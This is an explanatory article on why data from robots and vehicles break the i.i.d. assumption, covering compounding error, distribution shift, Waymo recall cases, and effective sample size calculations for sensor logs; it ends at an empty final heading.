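# Non-stationary data streams in robots and vehicles, and why the i.i.d. assumption fails

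## What the i.i.d. assumption says and how robots and vehicles break it

Robots and vehicles that use machine learning take in a data stream, a series of examples that arrive in time order while the machine works, such as camera frames paired with the steering commands from the same moment. The stream is usually non-stationary, meaning that its distribution (how often each kind of example occurs) changes over time. Most machine learning theory makes the simpler assumption that examples are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Each example is drawn from the same fixed distribution regardless of which examples came before, like balls drawn from an urn when each ball is put back and the urn is shaken before the next draw.

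An engineer who wrongly treats a vehicle's data as i.i.d. can calculate an error rate that looks precise but is wrong on the road.

### What follows when the data are i.i.d.

In supervised learning, the training data are pairs of an input and the correct output, such as a camera image and the label "pedestrian ahead". A loss function scores each prediction; the simplest gives 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training adjusts a model to minimize its average loss over the training examples. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, calls this average the empirical loss and contrasts it with the expected loss, the average over the distribution that generates the data. Users care about the expected loss, but nobody can observe it directly.

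Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, connects the two. For n i.i.d. examples, losses between 0 and 1, and a model that does not depend on those examples, it states:

P( |L̂ − L| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

Here L̂ is the average loss on the n examples, L is the expected loss and ε is any margin of error. The chance that the measured average misses the true one by ε or more falls exponentially as n grows. Solving for the margin shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, L̂ and L differ by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). At 95% confidence, 100 examples give the error rate to within about 14 percentage points, and 10,000 examples give it to within about 1.4. The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so each extra decimal digit of precision requires a hundred times as much data.

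If training picks the best of M candidate models on the same n examples, the chosen model is no longer independent of those examples. The bound on the failure probability then grows by a factor of M, because one candidate may do well on them by chance. *Machine Learning* (2025), a lecture note, makes the same allowance for having picked the candidate with the widest gap. Engineers therefore hold back some examples from training and measure the loss on those.

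Independence matters even more, because the proof of the inequality replaces the expectation of a product with a product of expectations, and that step requires independent examples. Seldin points out that with dependent examples the average may approach the true value more slowly, or never approach it at all. In an extreme case, a dataset might consist of one camera frame copied 10,000 times. The average loss over the copies would be only as informative as the loss on that one frame, but the formula with n = 10,000 would still give a margin of 1.4 points.

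### Policies and how they learn

A pedestrian detector only produces labels, but a robot also needs a policy, which is a rule that turns observations into actions. The policy is usually a neural network. A rollout is one run of a policy in the world or in a simulator, including the sequence of observations and actions it produces.

Behaviour cloning trains a policy by supervised learning to predict an expert's recorded actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as collecting demonstrations, choosing a type of model and a loss that measures how far the predicted actions are from the demonstrated ones, and minimising that loss. The expert is typically a human operator but can also be an existing controller.

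Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no expert. The policy acts and receives rewards, and training adjusts it to increase its expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. *LeRobot* (2026), which presents an open-source library for robot learning, describes behaviour cloning as the pragmatic alternative on real robots because it needs no hand-designed reward and reduces risky exploration. Developers also use cloning at large scale to train general-purpose robot models. Many of these are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large pretrained networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions.

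### Three ways a delivery vehicle breaks the assumption

A small delivery vehicle, for example, carries parcels along pavements at about 1.5 metres per second. Human operators drove it by remote control for some months. The log holds 30 camera frames per second with the operators' commands, and a team has trained a policy on this log by behaviour cloning.

Neighbouring samples in that log depend on each other. The vehicle moves five centimetres between two frames, so each image shows almost the same wall and parked car as the one before. An hour of driving gives 108,000 frames, and using that number as n in Hoeffding's formula gives a margin of 0.4 percentage points. If the hour contains only sixty distinct situations, using n = 60 gives a margin of about 18 points. The right n is closer to the effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would carry as much information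 as the correlated set. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) traces one way of handling this to work by Yu in 1994, who divided a series into nearly independent blocks and counted the blocks instead of the observations.

A faster camera would not help, because a higher sampling rate along the same path mostly adds redundant points, as Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026) note in *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*.

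The vehicle's actions also determine what its camera records next. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced the notation d_π for the distribution of states a vehicle visits when it follows policy π for T steps, averaged over those steps. A state describes the vehicle and its surroundings at one moment. Behaviour cloning minimises the average loss over d_expert, the distribution of states that the human operators visited. Once the vehicle drives itself, the relevant loss is the average over d_π.

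The operators kept to the middle of the pavement, so the log has few images from the edge of the kerb. A policy that steers slightly too far to one side brings the vehicle to the kerb, where the images are unfamiliar and another mistake is more likely. This growth of error over a rollout is called compounding error. Robot arms have the same problem. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp that leads to observations absent from the demonstrations. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) cautions that feedback control, which gives a robot new observations at every step, helps it respond to deviations but does not guarantee that the demonstrations cover every situation it gets into.

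Changing π therefore changes d_π. Suppose the team releases an update that gives pedestrians more room. On the same street, the vehicle now spends more time near the kerb, so the error rate the team measured for the old version no longer describes the new one. Ross and colleagues observe that when a system's dynamics are unknown and complex, the only way to learn about d_π is to run the policy and sample. The dependence also complicates training. Even if the loss in each state has a bowl shape with a single lowest point, the loss averaged over d_π may not have one, because changing the policy also changes the states being averaged.

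The world, the people in it and the machine itself also change. Sun and colleagues list wear, shifting payloads, changing terrain and interaction with humans among the reasons robot data are non-stationary. The delivery vehicle encounters roadworks and fallen leaves, while its lenses get scratched and its tyres wear down. Neither freezing the policy nor keeping only one frame per day would stop these changes.

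People make these causes harder to separate. Pedestrians who stopped to look at the vehicle in its first week may, a few months later, walk straight in front of it because they have learnt that it brakes. The vehicle has then helped to change its own environment. In a similar example Seldin gives from computer networks, past data can predict congestion on a link, but the prediction stops being true if operators reroute traffic because of it.

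### What changes, and how fast

Distribution shift is the general term for any difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it meets in use. It has two forms that call for different responses. In covariate shift, some inputs become more or less frequent while the right output for each input stays the same. In concept drift, the right output changes for the same input, or the same action starts to have a different effect. Typical changes for the delivery vehicle sort like this:

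| Change | Form | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Night falls | Covariate shift: dark images become common, and a pedestrian in a dark image still means "stop" | Recurring, every day |
| Tyres wear down | Concept drift: the same brake command at the same speed gives a longer stopping distance | Gradual, over months |
| Staff load a heavy parcel | Concept drift: the same motor command gives less acceleration | Sudden |
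| A fence goes up across a pavement | Covariate shift: images of a rare kind become common on that route | Sudden |
| Winter comes | Both: snow changes the images, and ice changes what steering and braking do | Recurring, every year, often with a sudden start |

*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes virtual drift, in which the inputs change but the right answers for all earlier inputs still hold, from real drift, in which those answers change. It also separates gradual drift, a slow transition in which old and new conditions overlap, from incremental drift, which passes through intermediate stages. Tyre wear is incremental by this definition, though in ordinary usage it is gradual. The difference between gradual and incremental drift rarely matters for a vehicle.

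Their more important distinction is between virtual drift that concentrates the data in a region the old data covered sparsely and virtual drift that opens up an entirely new region. If the operators recorded mostly in summer, the log contains only a few frames from dusk. By November most afternoon rounds take place at dusk, so the model depends for hours a day on the rough rule it learnt from those few frames. The first snowfall opens up a new region, because the log contains no snow. In both cases the old data remain correct, and the team mainly needs more data from the new conditions. Concept drift, by contrast, can make the old data wrong. After the tyres have worn, training on more of the braking points recorded in spring makes the policy worse.

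Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept drift can depend on the sensors. Worn tyres cause concept drift for a policy that receives only images and speed, because nothing in its input shows the loss of grip. If the input also includes a reliable measurement of wheel slip, much of the same wear becomes covariate shift, because high-slip inputs grow more frequent but the right braking point for each level of slip stays the same. Engineers can therefore sometimes turn concept drift into covariate shift, which is the easier problem, by measuring the hidden cause, provided the log also covers the high-slip cases.

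Gammelli and colleagues, like much of the robotics literature, use "covariate shift" for the mismatch that arises when a cloned policy leaves the expert's path. The term fits because the expert's correct action in each state has not changed. But it can confuse readers because the policy itself causes the mismatch, which would appear on the first day of service even if the environment never changed.

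### What shuffling a log does

Before training, engineers usually shuffle the log and feed the frames to the network in random order, so that each batch mixes frames from the whole log. Without shuffling, each batch would hold a few seconds of one street, and the network would keep adjusting itself to whichever street came last. RL systems get a similar effect by drawing training batches at random from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. *Continual Learning for Robotics* (Lesort, Lomonaco et al., 2019) describes the replay buffer as one way of approximating i.i.d. data.

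Shuffling hides the dependence between neighbouring frames without removing it. The 108,000 frames from one hour still show the same sixty situations. A random split puts near-copies of the same moment in both the training and test sets, which makes the test too easy.

Shuffling the log does not address the feedback from actions to inputs. Every frame still comes from d_expert, and reordering the frames cannot add images from the edge of the kerb, which the operators never recorded.

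Shuffling can do harm when the data change over time. It blends spring, summer and autumn into one average distribution that may not match any actual day. Where concept drift has occurred, the blended log contains different right answers for the same input. A network that minimises squared error will predict something near their mean, so it brakes too early for new tyres and too late for worn ones. Shuffling also discards the order that would reveal the trend. Seldin recommends randomly permuting a data set before splitting it, unless the order carries information worth keeping. For time-ordered data, he suggests training on the earlier part and validating on the later part, which gives at least an estimate of how much things vary over time.

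A team could in principle keep all its data, add each new day's log, reshuffle and retrain. Lesort and colleagues acknowledge that this leads back to the standard setting, but they note that the original data may be gone or off limits, an on-board computer may lack the memory or processing power, and often nobody knows when the conditions or the goal will change. Even where retraining is feasible, the model reflects only the data collected up to the previous day.

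### When a fixed log is close enough to i.i.d.

For some purposes, a fixed, large and varied log can still be treated as nearly i.i.d., especially if each sample is a whole drive instead of a frame. If the delivery log holds 2,000 drives on many routes, in different weather and with different operators, the drives may be close to independent of one another even though the frames within each are not. A team can then train a pedestrian detector on most of the drives, hold out the others whole for testing, and trust the result for the conditions that the log represents.

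Theory also supports this, at least for fitting a model. Many older results for dependent data divide the sample size by the mixing time, roughly the time a process takes to forget its past. *Learning with little mixing* (Ziemann and Tu, 2022) proves that, after an initial stretch of data called the burn-in, squared error can fall at the same rate as with i.i.d. data, up to constant factors. The result assumes that the true rule is among the candidate models, that the noise at each step is unpredictable from the past, and that the trajectories meet a further technical condition. *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (2024) also moves the mixing time into the burn-in, in a setting where the true rule may lie outside the candidate models. Under such conditions, dependence increases the data needed at the start but does not make every later hour of driving less informative.

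These theorems concern how well a model fits when each step brings fresh noise. They do not make the 108,000-frame error estimate above more reliable, because that estimate still averages the loss over only sixty situations.

Training on fixed logs can also work well in practice. *Physical AI* reports that policies trained on recorded human demonstrations have solved tasks that the RL methods in the same comparison could not. When a cloned policy fails, the survey suggests checking the data coverage, the training choices and the distribution shift at deployment rather than blaming supervised learning itself.

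Another option is to make the stream more like i.i.d. data. Sun and colleagues review ergodic control, which plans a robot's motion so that the share of time it spends in each region matches a chosen distribution in the long run. They report formal results showing that such motion reduces or removes temporal correlation in the data. A drone mapping a field can move this way, but a delivery vehicle has much less freedom in where it goes.

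The delivery team can therefore reliably use the fixed log to train the detector and a first version of the policy, and to compare two detectors on the same held-back drives. They cannot estimate from it how often the new policy will run off the kerb, because that rate depends on d_π and the log was recorded under d_expert.

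## Which deployments face the problem: roads, factories, homes, the air and rough ground

Most machines that learn from a data stream share the delivery vehicle's problems, though in different proportions. The wind around a drone may change every few seconds, while a robot in a care home may work for weeks before anyone moves the furniture. Machines also differ in how much of the change they cause themselves. The best-documented cases come from public roads, because companies in the United States must report safety defects in self-driving software to the regulator.

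### Robotaxis

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. When the company decides that its driving software has a safety defect, it files a recall with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The cars seldom go back to a workshop, because Waymo owns all of them and can send out new software or restrict where they drive.

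Waymo's May 2026 recall of 3,791 vehicles concerned flooded roads. On 20 April an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might be unable to cross, slowed down and carried on. That day Waymo narrowed its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it allows its cars to drive without a human. As an interim measure, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. Waymo was still developing the final remedy, which NHTSA required it to describe in an amended report.

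The car detected the water but responded wrongly, so the cause was probably not a shortage of flood images in the training data, even though floods are rare. A learned planner that had seen few examples of deep water at speed could have produced that response, and so could a threshold that an engineer set by hand. The interim measure doesn't show which was responsible, because it changed which roads the cars used, not how they handled water. It also depended on predicting where floods would occur. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and problems with cars driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026).

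The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles and concerned freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives a chronology that begins in Phoenix, where Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

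Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving from 25 June and finished the update by 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned works in advance and to let remote staff give more help to cars that had entered a zone.

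These thirteen events fell on only three days. Cars that run the same software and meet the same closure are likely to repeat the same mistake, so the thirteen incidents may provide far fewer than thirteen independent pieces of evidence. Data from different cars in a fleet can therefore be correlated, as neighbouring frames in a camera log are.

The June update did not end the incursions. Citing the later recall documents, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The company says none caused a collision or an injury.

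California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's driverless-car permits, barred Waymo from California freeways effective 11 November. The restriction applied to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Two incidents contributed directly to the order: three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another car appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which police cars hold back all lanes at once. A DMV spokesperson called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the incursions had recurred after the corrective measures that followed 18 May (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

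Published dates for the two incidents conflict. Potter gives 5 and 6 November in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. KQED, writing on 17 November, places both in the previous week, which would better fit the three incidents of 9 November.

Waymo then suspended freeway rides throughout the country, although the DMV has no authority outside California. The suspension affected the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which Aguilar Prieto (2026) counts as five of the company's 13 operating areas in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Rides on ordinary streets continued. Before lifting the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter notes that the agency has set no timetable.

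On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One was for the closed freeway lanes, and the company had no remedy yet beyond staying off freeways. The other was for intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision that led to the second recall. A Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had already completed the software update for that fault on 6 November.

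The two November faults involve different kinds of change. A closed lane is mostly covariate shift, like the fence across the delivery vehicle's pavement, whereas hand signals override the usual rules. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, compares hand signals with traffic breaks, where the police impose a temporary speed limit that isn't posted on any sign and may be unfamiliar to visitors to California. If the car can see the officer, its input contains the reason for the exception. Once a passing lorry hides the officer, the car may have to wait at a green light that it could drive through the next day, even though the junction looks the same. To distinguish these cases, a policy needs to use images from a few seconds earlier, when the officer was visible, as well as the current one.

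A car's own actions can also take it into unfamiliar scenes. Waymo said one possible explanation for the May incidents was that its software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. A car that swerves away from a hazard into a coned-off lane ends up among workers and machinery that a careful human driver would seldom see at close range. The delivery vehicle at the edge of the kerb was in a similar situation.

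Recall filings describe how the vehicles behaved and what the company changed. They are good evidence that roads produce conditions the software handles badly, but they seldom show whether missing training data was the cause. Waymo left the field for the cause blank in both the flood report and the construction report. It described the construction defect as the software giving other hazards the wrong priority "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. Too few examples of certain cone layouts might explain a recognition failure. A wrong priority might also come from the training data, or equally from a rule or penalty that engineers chose. An out-of-date map could send a car up a closed ramp even if its perception were perfect.

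An earlier case shows how hard it is to confirm that a fix has worked. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo's December 2025 software recall, made because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the update had failed. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. These counts do not give a failure rate, because the number of driverless cars also rose, from 3,791 in the May recall to 4,488 in November. Calculating one requires the miles driven or the number of buses and closures the cars encountered.

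### Driver assistance and trucks in bad weather

A driver-assistance system steers or brakes while a human remains responsible for the car. The owner can drive on any road in any weather, so the manufacturer is less able than Waymo to keep the car out of difficult conditions. Rain changes the data in two ways at once. Water on the windscreen blurs the camera image, but the system should still brake for a stopped car ahead, so this is covariate shift. Water on the road lengthens the stopping distance and so changes when the system should brake, which is concept drift for any system that cannot measure grip.

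In closed-course tests published in 2021, the American Automobile Association sprayed water over car windscreens to imitate moderate to heavy rain. Cars with automatic emergency braking hit a stopped vehicle in 17% of runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph. Cars with lane-keeping assistance left their lane in 69% of runs. Newer systems may well do better, but the tests show how much a change in the images can matter when the traffic situation stays the same. Low sun, fog and dust also degrade camera images. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. The system needed a supervising driver.

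Human supervision also distorts the log. In heavy rain, many drivers switch assistance off or intervene by taking over from or correcting the running policy. The recordings then contain few examples of what the system would have done in the worst weather. If a manufacturer calculates an error rate from the hours when assistance was on, the result applies to the conditions in which drivers trusted the system.

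For heavy trucks the change in grip matters more, because they travel fast and weigh so much. Ignoring the time it takes the brakes to engage, the shortest stopping distance on a level road is

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. At 65 mph, or 29 metres per second, the formula gives about 61 metres for a μ of 0.7, a plausible value for dry asphalt, and about 107 metres for a μ of 0.4, as on a wet road. On ice, with a μ of 0.1, it gives nearly 430 metres. A policy that learnt when to brake on dry roads would start far too late.

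A truck's load also changes from trip to trip. A fully loaded American articulated truck can weigh 36 tonnes, more than twice its empty weight, so the same engine force gives it less than half the acceleration. Swapping the trailer at a depot brings different brakes and tyres within minutes. Unlike with a patch of ice, the operator knows about this change in advance and can give the software the new weight before the truck leaves.

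Operators have dealt with weather largely by widening the permitted conditions step by step. Aurora, which began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025, started in daylight and fair weather and added night driving later that year. This keeps the early data close to the conditions the company tested. However, trucks stand idle in bad weather, and the company collects little driverless experience of the conditions it needs to add next.

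### The fixed factory cell

Factories have followed the same strategy for decades, and they can take it much further. In a conventional robot cell, a fixture holds each part in nearly the same position, lamps keep the lighting constant and a fence keeps people out. The robot repeats a programmed movement. Each cycle changes the scene because the robot moves a part, but the cell returns to its starting state before the next cycle.

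If an engineer treats a whole cycle as one example, the stream from such a cell can come close to i.i.d. The remaining variation comes from sources such as tool wear or a new batch of castings. Parts from one batch may share a flaw, so a thousand cycles on a single batch can be as unrepresentative as a thousand frames of one street. Larger changes happen when the factory introduces a new product. The staff know the date in advance, so they can stop the cell, change the program and test it before production resumes.

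General-purpose robots are now entering factories with fewer of these controls. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This proof of concept shows that a learned policy can do useful handling in a working factory, a harder setting than a laboratory bench.

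A production line nevertheless limits what the robot encounters. The range of parts is known, and the lighting and floor change little from shift to shift. If the 96% applies to each pick and failures are independent, the robot fails once in 25 picks on average, and the chance of 100 successful picks in a row is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7%. In practice, failures may cluster around one awkward part or one badly placed crate, in which case long runs of successes and runs of repeated failures would both be more common. Either way, the success rate was measured on those lines during that trial, so a factory manager who wanted to use the robot on another line would need to test it there.

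### Warehouses, shops and homes

Warehouse robots work indoors on flat floors, but the objects they handle keep changing. Suppliers alter their packaging, new products arrive every week, and a sale can make a rare item common overnight. Most of this is covariate shift, because a grip that holds a box still holds it when the printing changes. Some changes do call for a different action. If a supplier replaces a rigid carton with a similar-looking soft bag, the suction cup that held the carton may drop the bag.

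Picking robots also cause part of the shift. Suppose a bin holds eight easy items and two difficult ones, and the robot always takes the item with the highest predicted chance of a successful lift. After it has picked six easy items, two of each kind remain, so the share of difficult items has risen from 20% to 50%. The robot's success rate falls towards the bottom of the bin although neither the warehouse nor the policy has changed. A team that tests only on freshly filled bins will miss this. A failed grasp can also push an item into a corner, where it is harder to pick up.

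In shops, shelves fill and empty during the day, customers put goods back in the wrong place, and staff may rearrange a whole aisle in one evening. A robot that checks stock has little effect on the shelves, but one that restocks them changes what it will see on its next round.

Homes differ greatly from one another, even if each one changes slowly. On its first day, a household robot must cope with unfamiliar cupboards, pets and lighting, and with instructions phrased however its users speak. In a 2025 paper, the company Physical Intelligence tested how far varied training data can help. Its vision-language-action model, π0.5, carried out cleaning tasks in the kitchens and bedrooms of homes absent from the training data. The company also varied the number of locations in the training set. With about 100 locations, the model performed nearly as well as one trained with data from the test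 home itself.

That result suggests that much of the difference between homes is covariate shift, which broader data can cover. But it concerns only how well a robot does on arrival, and homes change over months of service, as when the family buys a new dishwasher or a child learns to walk. The robot changes the home too. If it puts the cups on a lower shelf, it will find them there tomorrow. People may also leave more on the table once they expect the robot to clear it. To learn how the robot will do across many households, a developer should count homes rather than hours, much as the delivery team counts drives rather than frames.

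### Service robots that run for weeks

Slow changes and rare faults may not show up in short trials, so STRANDS, an EU-funded research project, left mobile robots to work for weeks at a time in a care facility in Austria and a security company's offices in Britain. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2017) reports four deployments totalling 104 days of operation, in which the robots travelled 116 kilometres. The robots did jobs staff had asked for, such as patrolling and giving visitors information.

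The project measured total system lifetime, which is how long the robot was available for autonomous work before it had a failure it could not recover from or an expert had to step in without the robot having asked for help. In the first year, the longest run at each site was about a week. In the second, it was about 15 days at the care facility and 28 days at the offices. The typical time between failures was shorter. The improvement came from the whole system, including better engineering and recovery routines, so it does not isolate the effect of learning.

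Much of the change in such buildings follows the clock. Corridors fill at lunchtime, and doors that stand open during the day close at night. A robot that treated all its observations of a door as i.i.d. would learn only an average. For a door that is open half the time, it would predict a 50% chance at noon and at midnight. Krajník and colleagues, who worked on the project, used a method called FreMEn to keep the timing. It models the probability that the door is open at time t as

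p(t) = p₀ + Σⱼ pⱼ·cos(ωⱼt + φⱼ)

Here p₀ is the long-run average, and each term in the sum is a cycle with its own strength pⱼ, frequency ωⱼ and phase φⱼ. The robot finds the strongest cycles in its past observations, typically daily or weekly ones, and uses them to predict the future. This works for recurring change but cannot predict a one-off event, such as builders closing a corridor.

### Legged robots on rough ground

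For a legged robot outdoors, the surface can change at every step. A leg movement that works on dry rock can make the robot slip on rock covered with wet leaves. The robot's body also changes. Its joints loosen and its rubber feet wear smooth over months, and if it breaks a leg, its body is suddenly different from the one in its training data.

Cameras and laser scanners are of limited help because they measure the visible surface, and a foot sinks through tall grass or deep snow. Miki and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, trained a four-legged robot's controller in simulation with deliberately corrupted terrain measurements, and it learnt to rely on sensed joint and body movement when the two conflicted. The robot completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in the time recommended for human walkers. Training on a wide range of artificial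 faults prepared it for real ones, but one hike does not show how it would cope with a worn joint or a missing foot.

The robot changes the ground as it walks, by breaking the crust on snow or dislodging stones. A gait with hard landings also wears out its joints faster. A controller update that makes the robot quicker may therefore make its old motion data inaccurate sooner.

### Drones

A drone has no contact with the ground, so changes in the air affect it immediately. Drag grows roughly with the square of the speed of the air relative to the drone. When the wind doubles from 5 to 10 metres per second, a hovering drone must resist about four times the force. Gusts can cause this change within a second or two, and it is concept drift if the drone's model has no wind measurement in its input.

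Picking up a parcel causes a simpler change. If a 1-kilogram drone picks up a 200-gram load and keeps the thrust that held it hovering, that thrust supports only five-sixths of the total weight. The drone accelerates downwards at about 1.6 metres per second squared and drops 0.8 metres in the first second. Feedback control corrects most such errors by raising the thrust when the drone sinks, but a controller tuned for the empty drone may respond too slowly or swing the load. Releasing the parcel reverses the change just as suddenly.

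Some of the disturbance comes from the drone itself. Flying faster changes the airflow over its body, and close to the ground the air from its rotors adds lift. A policy trained at altitude can therefore make errors when landing, even without wind. The battery drains during each flight and loses capacity over months of use, so less thrust is available at the end of a flight than at the start.

### How the settings compare

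The speeds in the table are typical and can vary widely within a setting.

| Setting | What changes | How fast | Does the machine cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | Road works, floods, police directions, traffic | Minutes to days; seasons for weather | Partly: its route and manoeuvres decide which scenes it enters |
| Driver assistance | Visibility, grip, the roads the owner chooses | Seconds to hours | Partly: steering and braking do, and human takeovers shape the log |
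| Heavy trucks | Grip, load, trailer, weather | Minutes for weather; every trip for load | Partly: speed and braking affect what follows |
| Fixed factory cell | Tool wear, batches of parts, planned product changes | Weeks to months | Very little: each cycle restores the starting state |
| Warehouses and shops | Products, packaging, shelf contents | Every pick to every week | Strongly for picking and restocking, little for stock checks |
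| Homes | Layout, objects, users and their habits | At once on entering a new home, then over days to months | Partly: it moves objects, and people adjust to it |
| Indoor service robots | Doors, crowds, furniture | Daily and weekly cycles, with occasional sudden changes | Little, apart from people's reactions |
| Legged robots | Footing, joint wear, damage | Every step for footing; months for wear; at once for damage | Partly: it disturbs the ground and wears its own joints |
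| Drones | Wind, payload, battery | Seconds for wind; minutes for battery; at once for payload | Partly: speed and height change the airflow |

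## Measuring how dependent a sensor log is

In all of these settings, neighbouring readings resemble each other, and a team can measure how much independent information its log contains. The measurement needs one number per frame. The right number is the quantity the team wants to average, because brightness, speed and steering each stay similar for a different length of time. To find out how precise a measured error rate is, the delivery team can record 1 for each frame in which the pedestrian detector was wrong and 0 for every other frame.

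### Autocorrelation and effective sample size

Autocorrelation is the correlation between a series and a copy of itself shifted in time. Statisticians call the size of the shift the lag. For a series with mean m and variance σ², the autocorrelation at lag k is

ρₖ = average of (xᵢ − m)(xᵢ₊ₖ − m) / σ²

It equals 1 at lag zero and usually falls towards zero as the lag grows. Zięba (2010), in *Effective Number of Observations and Unbiased Estimators of Variance for Autocorrelated Data*, explains how these values determine the precision of an average. The variance of the average is σ²/n_eff instead of σ²/n, where

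n_eff = n / (1 + 2·Σₖ (1 − k/n)·ρₖ)

and the sum runs over all lags from 1 to n − 1. Correlation does not push the average up or down, but positive correlation makes it less precise. If every ρₖ is close to 1, n_eff is close to 1 as well, however many frames the log contains.

The sum has a simple answer for a first-order autoregressive series, in which each value is a fixed fraction ρ of the previous one plus fresh noise. The autocorrelation at lag k is then ρᵏ, and for a long series

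n_eff ≈ n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

Readings taken Δt apart have correlation ρ = exp(−Δt/T₀), where the correlation time T₀ is the lag at which the autocorrelation has fallen to about 37%. The formula holds whenever the autocorrelation falls exponentially with lag, so it also works for a series of zeros and ones.

Suppose the vehicle records for an hour at 10 frames per second, the detector is wrong in 2% of the 36,000 frames, and its errors have a correlation time of 5 seconds. Then ρ = exp(−0.1/5) ≈ 0.980, and n_eff is about 360. The standard error of the measured rate, which is its typical distance from the true rate, is √(0.02 × 0.98/n). This is about 0.07 percentage points with n = 36,000 and about 0.74 with n = 360. Treating every frame as independent would therefore give a 95% confidence interval of 1.9% to 2.1%, while using n_eff gives roughly 0.6% to 3.4%. The wider interval is still approximate,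 because the 720 wrong frames carry only about as much information as seven independent errors.

The frame rate hardly affects the result until the frames are several seconds apart:

| Frames kept | Frames in the hour | ρ between neighbours | n_eff | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per second | 108,000 | 0.993 | 360 | 0.74 |
| 10 per second | 36,000 | 0.980 | 360 | 0.74 |
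| 1 per second | 3,600 | 0.819 | 359 | 0.74 |
| 1 every 10 seconds | 360 | 0.135 | 274 | 0.85 |
| 1 per minute | 60 | near 0 | 60 | 1.81 |

Zięba shows that n_eff cannot exceed T/(2T₀) for a recording of length T, which here is 3,600/10, or 360. The sixty distinct situations assumed earlier for an hour of driving correspond to a correlation time of 30 seconds. *Effective sample size*, a manual page for the statistics program Stan, gives the rule that estimation error shrinks as 1/√n_eff, so the team would need four hours of similar driving to halve its standard error.

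The estimate of n_eff is itself uncertain. *Estimating the Effective Sample Size for an inverse problem in subsurface flows* (2024) tested several popular estimators on autoregressive series whose true n_eff was known, and the variance of the estimates grew in proportion to the length of the series. Because n_eff grows at the same rate, the relative error shrinks as the log gets longer. But an hour-long log cannot reveal dependence that lasts longer than an hour. The weather and the operator stayed the same throughout, so the figure of 360 applies only to that hour's conditions.

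Frames that add nothing to an average may still help in training. In *More Camera Frames, Better Driving?*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same driving scenes at different frame rates, up to 20 frames per second. They scored each model by the average distance between its predicted positions over the next three seconds and the recorded ones. For one compact model on the nuScenes dataset, the error fell from 1.19 metres at 2 frames per second to 1.10 metres at 6, its best rate. AutoVLA, a vision-language-action model with about 3 billion parameters, did best at the highest rate tested on all three datasets. Denser data also meant more training updates, but extra updates on the sparse data did not fully make up the difference. Another compact model trained at 2 frames per second beat AutoVLA's best result, so benefiting from more frames does not show that a model is better.

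Long waits are an easier case. *BLUE* (2026), which presents a driving model, thins them out by comparing the network's internal representations of neighbouring frames. It treats a run of L frames as redundant if each has a similarity of at least 0.99 to the next, and keeps about √L of them, with a minimum of two. A minute at a red light, recorded at 10 frames per second, would shrink from 600 frames to 25. The procedure removed about 15% of the training frames.

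### Mixing and blocking

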